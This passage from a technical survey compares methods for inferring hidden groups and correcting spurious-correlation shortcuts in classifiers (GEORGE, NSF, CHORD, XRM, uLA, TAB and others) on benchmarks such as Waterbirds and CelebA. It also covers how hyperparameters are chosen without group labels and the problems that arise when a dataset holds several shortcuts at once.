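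Even a small departure from the bias can blur a split based on errors. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate the effect for two classes. If a share $\rho$ of the examples is bias-aligned and the model departs from the biased rule on a share $\epsilon$ of them, the share of conflicting examples among its errors is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

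With 95% alignment, this is 72% at $\epsilon = 0.02$ but only 32% at $\epsilon = 0.10$.

Garg and colleagues' method repeatedly sends misclassified examples to separate branches of a tree-shaped network. The branches for hard examples received 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. Unlike EIIL, the method keeps this division in the final classifier, which therefore estimates each example's group as well as its class. Garg and colleagues also cite earlier publications in which EIIL reached worst-group accuracies of 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is higher than even the Group DRO result in Creager and colleagues' experiment, so the two training set-ups probably differed.

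### GEORGE: clustering the features within each class

GEORGE looks for groups in a network's features:

1. Train a network with ERM and take the features from its last hidden layer.
2. Reduce these features to one or two dimensions and cluster the examples of each class separately.
3. Train a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

GEORGE chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when examples lie close to their own cluster and far from the others. Ordinary clustering often missed small groups, so GEORGE also splits each cluster into five and keeps the parts that score better. It needs no group labels, even for validation.

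Sohoni and colleagues explain why a trained network's features should reveal the groups that matter. The network's prediction depends only on its features, so if two groups within a class had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. A large accuracy gap therefore means that the features at least partly separate the groups.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group. The digit task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9 with 95% of the 8s removed. The Group DRO figure for Waterbirds is the one Garg and colleagues list.

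| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 90.7 |
| Digits with few 8s | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 |

GEORGE closed about half of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on Waterbirds, but only about a quarter on CelebA.

### When clusters miss the group

On CelebA, the most relevant cluster captured 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of the cluster. For waterbirds on land, the figures were 91% and 19%. On both datasets, GEORGE reduced the features to a single number, each example's position relative to the network's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering on this number essentially means picking the examples the network got wrong or nearly wrong. GEORGE is therefore closer to JTT on these two benchmarks than its description suggests.

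Better features can fix the CelebA result. Sohoni and colleagues replaced the ERM network's features with those of BiT, which was pretrained on a very large image collection. Blond men then made up 93% of the relevant cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But BiT's features worked less well on all the other datasets, and on the digits the 8s never formed a cluster of their own. BiT's silhouette score was lower even on CelebA, so someone using that score to choose features without group labels would have picked the wrong ones there.

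Finding a group does not guarantee better accuracy on it. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, about half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the images with and without patches almost perfectly. In 70% of runs, it also separated out benign lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, a group it had no labels for. Yet performance did not improve noticeably on either group, and Group DRO with the true patch labels also did not help. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these images are inherently harder.

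Creager and colleagues measured 12.8% accuracy for GEORGE on the two-class Colored MNIST, slightly below ERM. They suggest that the wrong labels caused this, because each of GEORGE's groups contains only one class. This explanation seems incomplete. If the clusters had separated the colours within each class, Group DRO would have had the four combinations of label and colour as its groups, and its objective favours shape with those groups. More likely, the clusters did not separate the colours well enough.

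Like GEORGE, the clustering method SpRAy produces inaccurate group labels. SpRAy clusters maps of the image regions that influenced a classifier's decisions. When *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested it, as few as 20% of its labels were correct for some minority groups, and correction methods usually worked less well with its labels than with the true ones.

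### Distances to class centres

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, replace the reference classifier's predictions with distances between features. Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), still uses the features of an ERM network. It averages them within each class to get a class centre $C_k$, then computes for each example

$$d(x) = \|x - C_y\|^2 - \min_{u \neq y} \|x - C_u\|^2.$$

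If $d(x)$ is positive, the example lies closer to another class's centre than to its own, and NSF treats it as bias-conflicting.

Suppose each image has a background feature, which is 2 for water and −2 for land, and a bird feature, which is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. If 95% of the birds in each class appear on their matching background, the class centres are (1.8, 1) for waterbirds and (−1.8, −1) for landbirds. A waterbird on land, at (−2, 1), has a squared distance of 14.4 from its own centre and 4.0 from the other, so NSF flags it. Averaging the waterbirds on water with those on land, with equal weight for each group, gives (0, 1), which keeps the bird feature and cancels the background feature.

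NSF then learns to rescale each feature so that examples move towards these neutral averages, which shrinks the features that carry the bias. Finally, it retrains the last layer on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged examples, leaving out flagged ones that the rescaling does not bring back to their own class. On Waterbirds, rescaling alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%, balanced sampling alone to 86.9%, and the two together to 91.4%.

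The method assumes that the bias is strong. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, the background feature is $B$ times as large as the bird feature, and the distances separate the groups exactly if

$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1.$$

$B$ must be at least 1.05 at 95% alignment and more than 2.2 at 60%. The paper acknowledges that NSF may not work for weaker biases.

### Groups from the network in training

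EIIL, GEORGE and NSF infer groups from an already trained network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProME* that such groups may not suit the new network's representation. ProME takes a snapshot of the new network partway through training and measures how much more similar each example is to the average of its own class than to the other class. It splits the examples at the median of this margin and continues training with an invariance penalty across the two halves.

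A median split makes the environments equal in size but limits how much they can differ. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images are bias-conflicting, so they make up at most about 10% of the low-margin half. ProME's average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. That access is considerable, because ProME refits its last layer on group-labelled validation data.

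### CHORD: several representations

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, which extends NSF by using several networks to propose groups. For most of the image tasks, CHORD uses six pretrained encoders alongside the network it is debiasing. Each encoder splits every class with NSF's distance rule. Each split records only which examples belong together, so CHORD can compare splits from different encoders without aligning their features.

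An encoder may split a class by something irrelevant to the original network, such as the pose of a face. CHORD therefore tests each split in the original network's features. It learns a rescaling that shrinks the difference between the two parts of each class, then checks which outlying examples move back to their own class. It treats those examples as bias-conflicting and samples them more often when the splits from several encoders identify them. It then retrains only the last layer.

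| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | NSF | CHORD | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 84.3 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 68.1 | 73.1 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.1 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 31.2 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 74.5 |

The CelebA result is the most convincing. Both methods fit their corrections on the validation set, without using its group labels, and CelebA's validation set has roughly the same bias as its training set. In the Waterbirds validation set, the background is unrelated to the type of bird, so retraining on those images should reduce the bias even if the inferred groups are poor. NSF's theoretical condition also cannot hold for class centres computed on the Waterbirds validation set, because $2\rho - 1$ is about zero.

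The lead over Group DRO on CivilComments is also hard to interpret. In CHORD's comparison, the older methods, including two that use group labels, score between 68.7% and 70.1%, while the four newest score between 79.5% and 80.5%. Li and colleagues state that the group definitions are the same, but the gap of more than nine points between older and newer methods suggests that the set-ups differ in some other way.

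Further tests on CelebA support using several encoders. When Li and colleagues replaced all six encoders' splits with random ones of the same size, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%. CHORD also raised worst-group accuracy for gender from 87.2% to 96.0% when they swapped the target and the bias attribute.

Researchers can train CHORD without choosing one definition of the groups. On CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions, Li and colleagues evaluated one model on groups defined by sex, by race, by age in two different ways, and by sex and race together. Worst-group accuracy rose under all five definitions, from 59.6% to 67.0% on average, although CHORD used none of these attributes in training. Separate Group DRO models trained for each definition averaged 59.2%, but Li and colleagues had not tuned them.

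CHORD still depends on the bias of the original network, because the added encoders can only help select from the examples that this network places closer to another class. In World B, where colour is the right cue and ERM relies on it, those examples would mostly be images whose colour disagrees with the label. Giving them extra weight would push the classifier towards shape, the unstable feature.

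## Choosing hyperparameters without knowing the bias

Nearly all of these methods have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. LfF has the exponent $q$, JTT has the length of its first stage and the upweighting factor, and ReBias and Learned-Mixin+H each have a penalty strength. The usual procedure is to train a model with each candidate setting and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a held-out validation set. If the validation set has the same bias as the training set, this procedure favours models that rely on that bias.

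JTT with an upweighting factor of 1 is the same as ERM. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ERM's average accuracy was 4.0 points higher than JTT's on Waterbirds and 7.6 points higher on CelebA. Choosing hyperparameters for the highest average accuracy would therefore tend to reduce JTT to ERM.

Early stopping can cause a similar problem. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on Waterbirds, a network's accuracy on bias-aligned validation images fell for many epochs before recovering, while its accuracy on bias-conflicting ones was still improving. Average accuracy also fell temporarily, so a rule that stops training when average accuracy drops would stop it just as the network was starting to rely less on the shortcut.

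Fixed default settings are not an easy way out, because the best values differ between datasets. Liu and colleagues' searches, which used group labels, chose these:

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, first-stage epochs | 60 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| JTT, upweighting factor | 100 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| LfF, $q$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

Dataset size explains much of the variation in the first row, since 60 passes through Waterbirds cover about 288,000 images and one pass through CelebA covers 163,000. The differences in $q$ are harder to predict. On CivilComments, the best version of LfF used $q = 0.00001$, which makes generalised cross-entropy almost identical to ordinary cross-entropy. It therefore effectively trained without the loss that is meant to keep its biased model biased.

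### JTT's tuning experiment

Liu and colleagues measured how much their results depended on group labels in the validation set. They tuned each of three methods twice, once for average validation accuracy and once for worst-group validation accuracy.

| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
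|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three did worse than the paper's ERM models, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Liu and colleagues had tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which make it easier for a network to memorise the conflicting examples.

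Liu and colleagues used group information in another way for the CVaR DRO result on CelebA, by calculating the chosen value of $\alpha$ from the size of the smallest group in the training set.

JTT needs only a small number of group labels. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with reduced validation sets:

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
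| All | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| One fifth | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| One twentieth | 76.0 | 82.2 |

According to the paper's caption, accuracy dropped on CelebA when the validation set was cut to a twentieth of its size, but the paper's figures show the drop on Waterbirds. A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training set, only about seven of the 60 show a waterbird on land, so a single error changes that group's accuracy by 14 points. The reduced CelebA set would contain only eight or nine blond men, yet accuracy on CelebA did not fall. This may be because the CelebA search had only two first-stage lengths to choose from, while the Waterbirds search had three. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that trying fewer settings lowered the risk of picking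 a biased model that happened to fit the few minority examples in the validation set.

A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, which someone who already knows the bias can label with little work. But they could also train on those labels. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues argue in *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2023) that a small set with group labels is enough to retrain a network's last layer and get excellent worst-group accuracy. The figures that Garg and colleagues collected support this. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on group-balanced validation data, reached 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA, both more than five points above JTT.

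Estimates differ on how much the validation labels help by themselves. Tsirigotis and colleagues quote an earlier experiment in which ERM tuned with bias labels reached 86.7% on Waterbirds, the same as JTT, and 77.8% on CelebA. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments, ERM scored 66.4% on Waterbirds whether they tuned it with group labels or only with class labels, and on CelebA the group labels added less than a point. The range of settings in each search may explain the difference, since labels can help only if the search includes a good model.

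### What the original papers did

Clark and colleagues followed earlier work in choosing the entropy penalty of Learned-Mixin+H using the test set, which they called an important caveat. They would have preferred a development set with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets had one. The chosen penalties ranged from 0.005 on two of the artificial biases to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD, a factor of 400, so guessing a good value in advance would have been difficult.

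The plain product and Learned-Mixin have no such setting, so comparing them with Learned-Mixin+H shows which gains depend on this choice. On VQA-CP, Learned-Mixin alone accounts for 9.5 of the 12.9 points that Learned-Mixin+H gains. On Adversarial SQuAD it accounts for none, so the whole gain depends on a penalty chosen with test data. Learned-Mixin also gave no gain on one version of TriviaQA-CP, a question-answering dataset that Clark and colleagues built by leaving one kind of question out of the training set and testing on it. With questions about places left out, Learned-Mixin and ordinary training both answered 41.2% exactly right, compared with 44.4% for the plain product and 47.8% for Learned-Mixin+H.

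Nam and colleagues left $q$ at 0.7 for every dataset, so their results show that LfF can work without tuning $q$ to the bias. For CelebA, they used the official validation images as their test set. They trained for 100 epochs on Colored MNIST, 200 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, 50 on CelebA and 90 on BAR, but gave no rule for choosing these numbers, so their paper doesn't give users a way to decide when to stop training.

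### Validating with a biased model

uLA, the 2023 method from Tsirigotis and colleagues, replaces the missing validation labels with the predictions of the biased model that it also uses for training. For $K$ classes, the validation score of a model $f$ is

$$\text{BalAcc}(f) = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{y,\, \hat{y}_B} \text{acc}(f;\, y, \hat{y}_B),$$

where the last term is $f$'s accuracy on validation examples with true class $y$ and biased prediction $\hat{y}_B$. With few classes, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues use the lowest of these accuracies instead of the average.

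Suppose a validation set has 500 images in each of two classes, 95% of them with the expected background, and the biased model uses only the background. The four combinations of class and biased-model prediction then contain 475, 25, 25 and 475 images. A classifier that also uses only the background is right on 95% of all images, but its score, the mean of its accuracies on the four combinations, is 50% because it gets every image in the two small combinations wrong. A classifier that is right 90% of the time in every combination scores 90%, so it would be selected instead.

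The score stops working if the biased model learns the target attribute. If that model classified every validation image correctly, the two small combinations would be empty, and the background classifier would get the highest score, 95%. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested how well the score tracked unbiased test accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images. The correlation across hyperparameter settings was 0.82 with their biased model, a linear classifier on features learned without class labels, and 0.69 with a biased model trained end to end on the class labels.

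uLA reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA with no group labels in training or validation. JTT, tuned with group labels, was about equal on Waterbirds and five points lower on CelebA. One weakness is that the same biased model guides both training and validation. If it had learned the wrong attribute, as it might in World B, the validation score would favour models with the same mistake.

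### Validating with inferred groups

XRM, from Pezeshki and colleagues, also infers groups for the validation set. Error-based methods such as JTT and EIIL have to stop training their first network at the right moment. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues found that such an approach reached 79% worst-group accuracy with exact early stopping and 68% without it. In their view, using human labels to find that moment defeats the purpose of inferring groups.

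XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the training data. At each step, it may replace an example's label with the prediction $\hat{y}$ of the network that did not train on that example. The probability of replacement is

$$\left(p_{\hat{y}} - \frac{1}{K}\right) \frac{K}{K-1},$$

where $p_{\hat{y}}$ is that network's confidence. With two classes, a confidence of 0.5 gives a probability of 0 and a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.8. Confident mistakes thus become training labels, which makes both networks rely more on the bias. XRM keeps the hyperparameters that lead to the most changed labels at the end of training. It then divides all training and validation examples by whether either network misclassifies them.

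Using these groups for both training and tuning, Group DRO scored 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% with human labels. With only class labels, it scored 67.3% and 68.4%. The number of changed labels is a plausible guide when most confident mistakes come from the bias. Mislabeled examples could also raise this number, so it might be less reliable on noisy datasets.

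In 2026, Garg and colleagues defined validation groups using their tree-shaped network's own division of examples into easy and hard. They tuned every setting to maximize accuracy on the worst of these groups, and reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. Across the stages of a training run, the rank correlation between this measure and true worst-group accuracy was 0.92 on CelebA and 0.87 on Waterbirds, but only 0.43 on the digits with few 8s. ERM already does well on those digits, so its errors are little help in identifying the rare group's examples.

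Inferred groups can also make validation useless. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that on one dataset, Follicles, the link between validation and test accuracy was fragile even with true group labels. With labels from SpRAy, the clustering method described earlier, the link disappeared, and choosing a model by validation accuracy was about as good as choosing at random. The study suggests that SpRAy may have found a different spurious correlation from the one in the test.

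Waterbirds is a lenient test of selection without group labels because its validation images are balanced, so a model that relies on the background gets a lower average accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports strong worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with settings chosen by average validation accuracy, but limits this conclusion to validation data that resemble the test data. Building such a validation set normally requires knowing the bias. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues removed the advantage of balanced validation data by weighting the validation groups to match the training set.

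### TAB: removing the settings

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' method, Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB), adds no hyperparameters to tune. It trains a helper network and records the loss on every training example after each epoch. It then splits each class into two groups by applying a standard clustering algorithm to the loss histories. TAB repeats randomly chosen examples from the smaller group until the two are equal in size, and trains a new network on the result. Because the loss histories include the early epochs, they can be used to identify examples that were hard early in training without choosing a particular epoch.

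They compared TAB with LfF and JTT, choosing the settings of the older methods by average validation accuracy. They define the price of unawareness as

$$\frac{\text{worst-group accuracy with the best setting}}{\text{worst-group accuracy with the setting chosen by validation accuracy}}.$$

In the table, multiplying by this ratio gives the approximate accuracy with the best setting.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, chosen setting | Waterbirds, mean of all settings | Waterbirds, best setting | CelebA, chosen setting | CelebA, mean of all settings | CelebA, best setting |
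|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9 | 27.2 | 46 | 34.8 | 24.5 | 35 |
| LfF | 51.1 | 51.7 | 68 | 40.0 | 45.6 | 67 |
| JTT | 44.5 | 49.6 | 60 | 37.8 | 41.1 | 47 |
| TAB | 55.9 | 55.9 | 56 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40 |

For LfF and JTT, choosing by validation accuracy was no better on these two datasets than picking a setting at random, and usually worse. TAB did best on Waterbirds among the methods without group labels and tied with LfF on CelebA. Its price of unawareness is 1, but so is that of any method with nothing to tune, even a poor one. With their best settings, LfF and JTT would both have beaten TAB on both datasets. All the scores are low compared with Liu and colleagues' results, partly because this experiment used a smaller network and only 15% of CelebA's training images.

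TAB did poorly on CelebA because its clustering step picked out 41% of the conflicting images, and repeating the smaller clusters raised the conflicting share of the training data from 0.8% to only 9.4%. On Waterbirds, the share rose from 5% to 66%. TAB does need less computation than a full hyperparameter search for JTT, which took almost 15 times as long, although a single TAB run took up to 2.5 times as long as ERM on coloured digits.

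Kumar's blurring test removes only one hyperparameter, the stopping epoch. It also adds one, the size of the blur, which Kumar fixed at about a tenth of the image's width.

### Three meanings of "no labels"

"Needs no labels" can mean that a method uses no group labels in training, that it uses none in training or validation, or that its user does not have to know that a bias exists. All the methods in the table train without group labels.

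| Method | How its designers chose the settings | What the user has to know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Learned-Mixin+H | Accuracy on the test set | What the bias is |
| JTT | Worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data | What the bias is, to label the groups |
| LfF, as published | Fixed values | The bias is easier to learn than the target |
| uLA | Groups from a biased model's predictions | The biased model relies on the bias |
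| XRM with Group DRO | Number of changed labels, then inferred groups | Confident mistakes come from the bias |
| TAB | No settings of its own; learning rate and weight decay taken from ERM | The smaller cluster contains more conflicting examples |

Published comparisons often fail to distinguish the first two meanings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports choosing the final version of every model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but the scores do not show what a user without such labels would get. Validation labels also specify which biases a method should address, as *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes.

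None of these methods fully meets the third description, because each assumes something about how a bias would appear. A user who does not know whether a dataset is biased also needs a method that does little harm if the dataset is unbiased. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with no known bias. Average accuracy was 74.8% for ERM, 74.0% for LfF, 73.0% for TAB and 69.9% for JTT. Applying TAB or LfF as a precaution lowered average accuracy by less than two points, while JTT lowered it by almost five. If CUB does contain an unknown bias, these averages do not measure whether any of the methods reduced it, which would require labels for the affected groups.

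## How the methods fared in independent comparisons

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the networks, tuning budgets and datasets differ. Shrestha and colleagues removed many of these differences by running seven debiasing methods themselves, with one network for each dataset and one rule for choosing settings. No method did best on all three of their datasets. LfF had by far the largest gain on one but did worse than ordinary training on another.

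Five of the seven methods train with bias labels: Group DRO, IRM, Learning Not to Learn, RUBi and group upweighting, which divides each example's loss by the size of its group. Shrestha and colleagues replaced RUBi's usual question-only branch with one that predicts the class from the bias label. LfF and spectral decoupling train without bias labels. But Shrestha and colleagues chose settings by unbiased accuracy on validation data, so even these two methods benefited from knowledge of the bias.

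### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proposed spectral decoupling in *Gradient Starvation*. The title refers to what happens when a network learns one feature quickly. Examples that this feature already classifies well then produce very small gradients, so the network learns little else from them. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1, the network's output is $f(x)$, and the margin is $m = y f(x)$. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to $m$ has size $1/(1 + e^m)$, which is 0.5 at $m = 0$ but only 0.007 at $m = 5$. If colour alone gives an image a margin of 5, that image has almost no influence on whether the network learns shape. Spectral decoupling adds a penalty on the outputs:

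$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-m_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i f(x_i)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two terms balance at a margin of about 1.6, where the cross-entropy gradient is still 0.16.

On the two-class Colored MNIST, spectral decoupling scored 68.4% without environment labels, compared with 67.1% for IRM and 23.7% for ordinary training. The settings for all the methods were chosen on the test environment, which Pezeshki and colleagues accept is unrealistic. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned colour, and on blank coloured images it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it was less confident on those images, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. The pooled data are the same in World A and World B, so the same settings should also make the network prefer shape in World B, where shape is the unreliable cue.

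For CelebA, the training loss penalised the distance between the output and a target value, with a separate target and penalty strength for each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%. The separate settings can also compensate for blond hair being rare, so some of this gain may come from class balancing.

### Results on three datasets

The first two datasets in Shrestha and colleagues' comparison are the CelebA hair-colour task and their own Biased MNIST, which is different from Bahng and colleagues' dataset of the same name. Shrestha and colleagues' version has seven bias attributes: background colour, digit colour, digit position, the shape and colour of the distracting objects in the other grid cells, and texture type and colour. Each attribute has ten possible values, one paired with each digit, and takes the paired value in 70% of training images. If the attributes vary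 independently, about 8% of the images match on all seven.

The third dataset, GQA-OOD, consists of questions about photographs. For each kind of question, such as the colour of bags, it separates questions with common answers from those with rare ones. The score is the mean of the accuracies on these two groups.

| Unbiased accuracy (%) | Bias labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST, seven biases | GQA-OOD |
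|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Learning Not to Learn | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRM | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| LfF | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

On CelebA, LfF raised accuracy on blond men only slightly, from 42.8% to 46.1%, and lowered it in the other three groups. Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce the published LfF result. With the original exponent of 0.7, accuracy was 86% on blond men but low on everyone else, so they used 0.1. Spectral decoupling had the best CelebA score, but Shrestha and colleagues took its class-specific targets from the original paper. They ran each method only once on CelebA and GQA-OOD, so differences of a point or less on those datasets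 mean little.

LfF gained 14.6 points on Biased MNIST, which is surprising because on Zhao and colleagues' two-colour digits it learned to avoid only the stronger of two biases. The seven biases in Biased MNIST are equally strong, so LfF's biased model may have used several of them at once.

The averages in the last two columns are somewhat unfair to methods that use bias labels, because they combine runs with very different labels. On GQA-OOD, IRM scored 47.2%, the best result for any method, when the labels defined only two groups, common and rare answers. Its score fell to 33.8% with 133,328 groups. Group DRO scored 46.9% with the same two groups and 10.8% with 115 groups.

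### Labelled and hidden biases

Shrestha and colleagues measured how much a model relies on an attribute by subtracting its accuracy on images where the attribute conflicts with the digit from its accuracy on images where the two match. With ordinary training, this gap was 31.2 points for background colour and 30.0 for the shape of the distracting objects. Group upweighting with labels for background colour cut the background colour gap to 3.1 points but raised the shape gap to 35.6. LfF lowered six of the seven gaps, but they still ranged from 15.8 to 28.4 points.

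Every method had a small gap on the remaining attribute, the digit's position. Convolutional networks have difficulty using position. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supply the coordinates, the gaps rose from 2.2–8.7 points to 11.1–25.6 points, so whether a correlation becomes a shortcut depends partly on the network's architecture.

Their paper states that every method with bias labels did worse than ordinary training on this dataset, but RUBi beat ordinary training in four of its seven runs, reaching 49.5% with labels for the distracting objects' colour. Its average is low mainly because it scored 24.0% with labels for the digit's colour and 26.6% with labels for the digit's position.

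Another test added the seven sets of labels cumulatively. Going from one labelled attribute to all seven lowered the accuracy of Group DRO from 25.2% to 16.6%, IRM from 38.3% to 21.8%, and RUBi from 34.5% to 10.0%, the level of random guessing. Learning Not to Learn also fell to 10.0%. Group upweighting dropped from 21.5% with one attribute to 12.6% with three, but rose to 44.0% with seven, slightly above ordinary training.

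That recovery may have little to do with debiasing. Seven attributes and ten digits allow 100 million groups. If the attributes vary independently, at least two of them conflict with the digit in about two thirds of the images. In a set the size of MNIST, most of these images share a group with very few others, so they receive similar weights, and the method approaches ordinary training on the less biased part of the data.

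### Changing the validation data

The ranking also depends on how closely the validation data resemble the test data. Shrestha and colleagues chose models by the score

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^\alpha\, \text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^\alpha},$$

where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the training data and $\text{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on that group. All groups count equally at $\alpha = 0$, and they count in proportion to their size at $\alpha = 1$. On CelebA, blond men make up 0.85% of the score at $\alpha = 1$ and 91% at $\alpha = -1$.

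They trained nine versions of each method, with different learning rates and weight decays, and varied $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. Accuracy on blond men varied most for group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, three of the methods that had done well on CelebA. Learning Not to Learn and IRM were more stable but did not improve on ordinary training. As in Liu and colleagues' tuning experiment, a method's gain could depend on tuning its settings for the right groups.

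### Two shortcuts at once

The same problem occurs in images more realistic than those in Biased MNIST. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car and a second object onto a photographed background. The task is to distinguish city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the second object, which might be a stop sign or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training images. Both are mismatched in only about 20 of the 8,000 training images.

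The table gives the drop from in-distribution accuracy when one or both cues are misleading. For JTT and EIIL, the number of epochs refers to the first-stage model.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Drop, background misleading | Drop, object misleading | Drop, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
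| LfF | 97.2 | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT, 1 epoch | 95.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, 2 epochs | 94.6 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | 95.5 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, 2 epochs | 95.5 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training the first-stage model for one extra epoch changed which shortcut JTT and EIIL reduced, and no single stopping point exposes both the background and second-object shortcuts well. After one epoch of ordinary training, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. A first-stage model stopped after one epoch therefore errs mostly on images where the background is misleading, and upweighting those errors leaves the second object as a useful cue.

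Bias labels that cover only one shortcut do not solve the problem. With labels for the background alone, Group DRO reduced the accuracy drop from a misleading background to 4.2 points but raised the drop from a misleading object to 26.9. With labels for both, the drops were 10.9 points for the background, 3.6 for the object, and 16.4 when both were misleading.

The Last Layer Ensemble in the final row is Li and colleagues' own method. It trains a separate output layer for each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds, and another layer that estimates which output layers to trust. It needs no bias labels, but the designer has to know what the shortcuts are and how to alter them.

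Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why removing one shortcut can do damage. In a simplified linear model, each feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ has a strength of $s = \ln(p/(1-p))$. Training on edited images that randomise a shortcut removes it from the decision. The model is then right on a group of images where the target feature is correct if

$$s_{\text{target}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0,$$

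where the sums cover only the shortcuts that remain.

Suppose the target feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, the background 85% and the second object 80%, which gives strengths of 1.10, 1.73 and 1.39. When only the background is misleading, the total is 1.10 − 1.73 + 1.39 = 0.75, so the classifier is right, but only because the object helps. Removing the object shortcut lowers the total to 1.10 − 1.73 = −0.64, which makes the classifier wrong. When both the background and the object are misleading, removing the object shortcut raises the total from −2.02 to −0.64. In this model, the removal never hurts the worst group, though it can hurt other groups.

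Alavi tested these predictions with logistic regression, and 98.4% of the predicted accuracy losses occurred. When only half of the training inputs were edited, 35% occurred, because the shortcut kept some of its weight. Alavi also reports the predicted pattern in deep networks, but the exact condition applies only to the linear model.

### Class balancing

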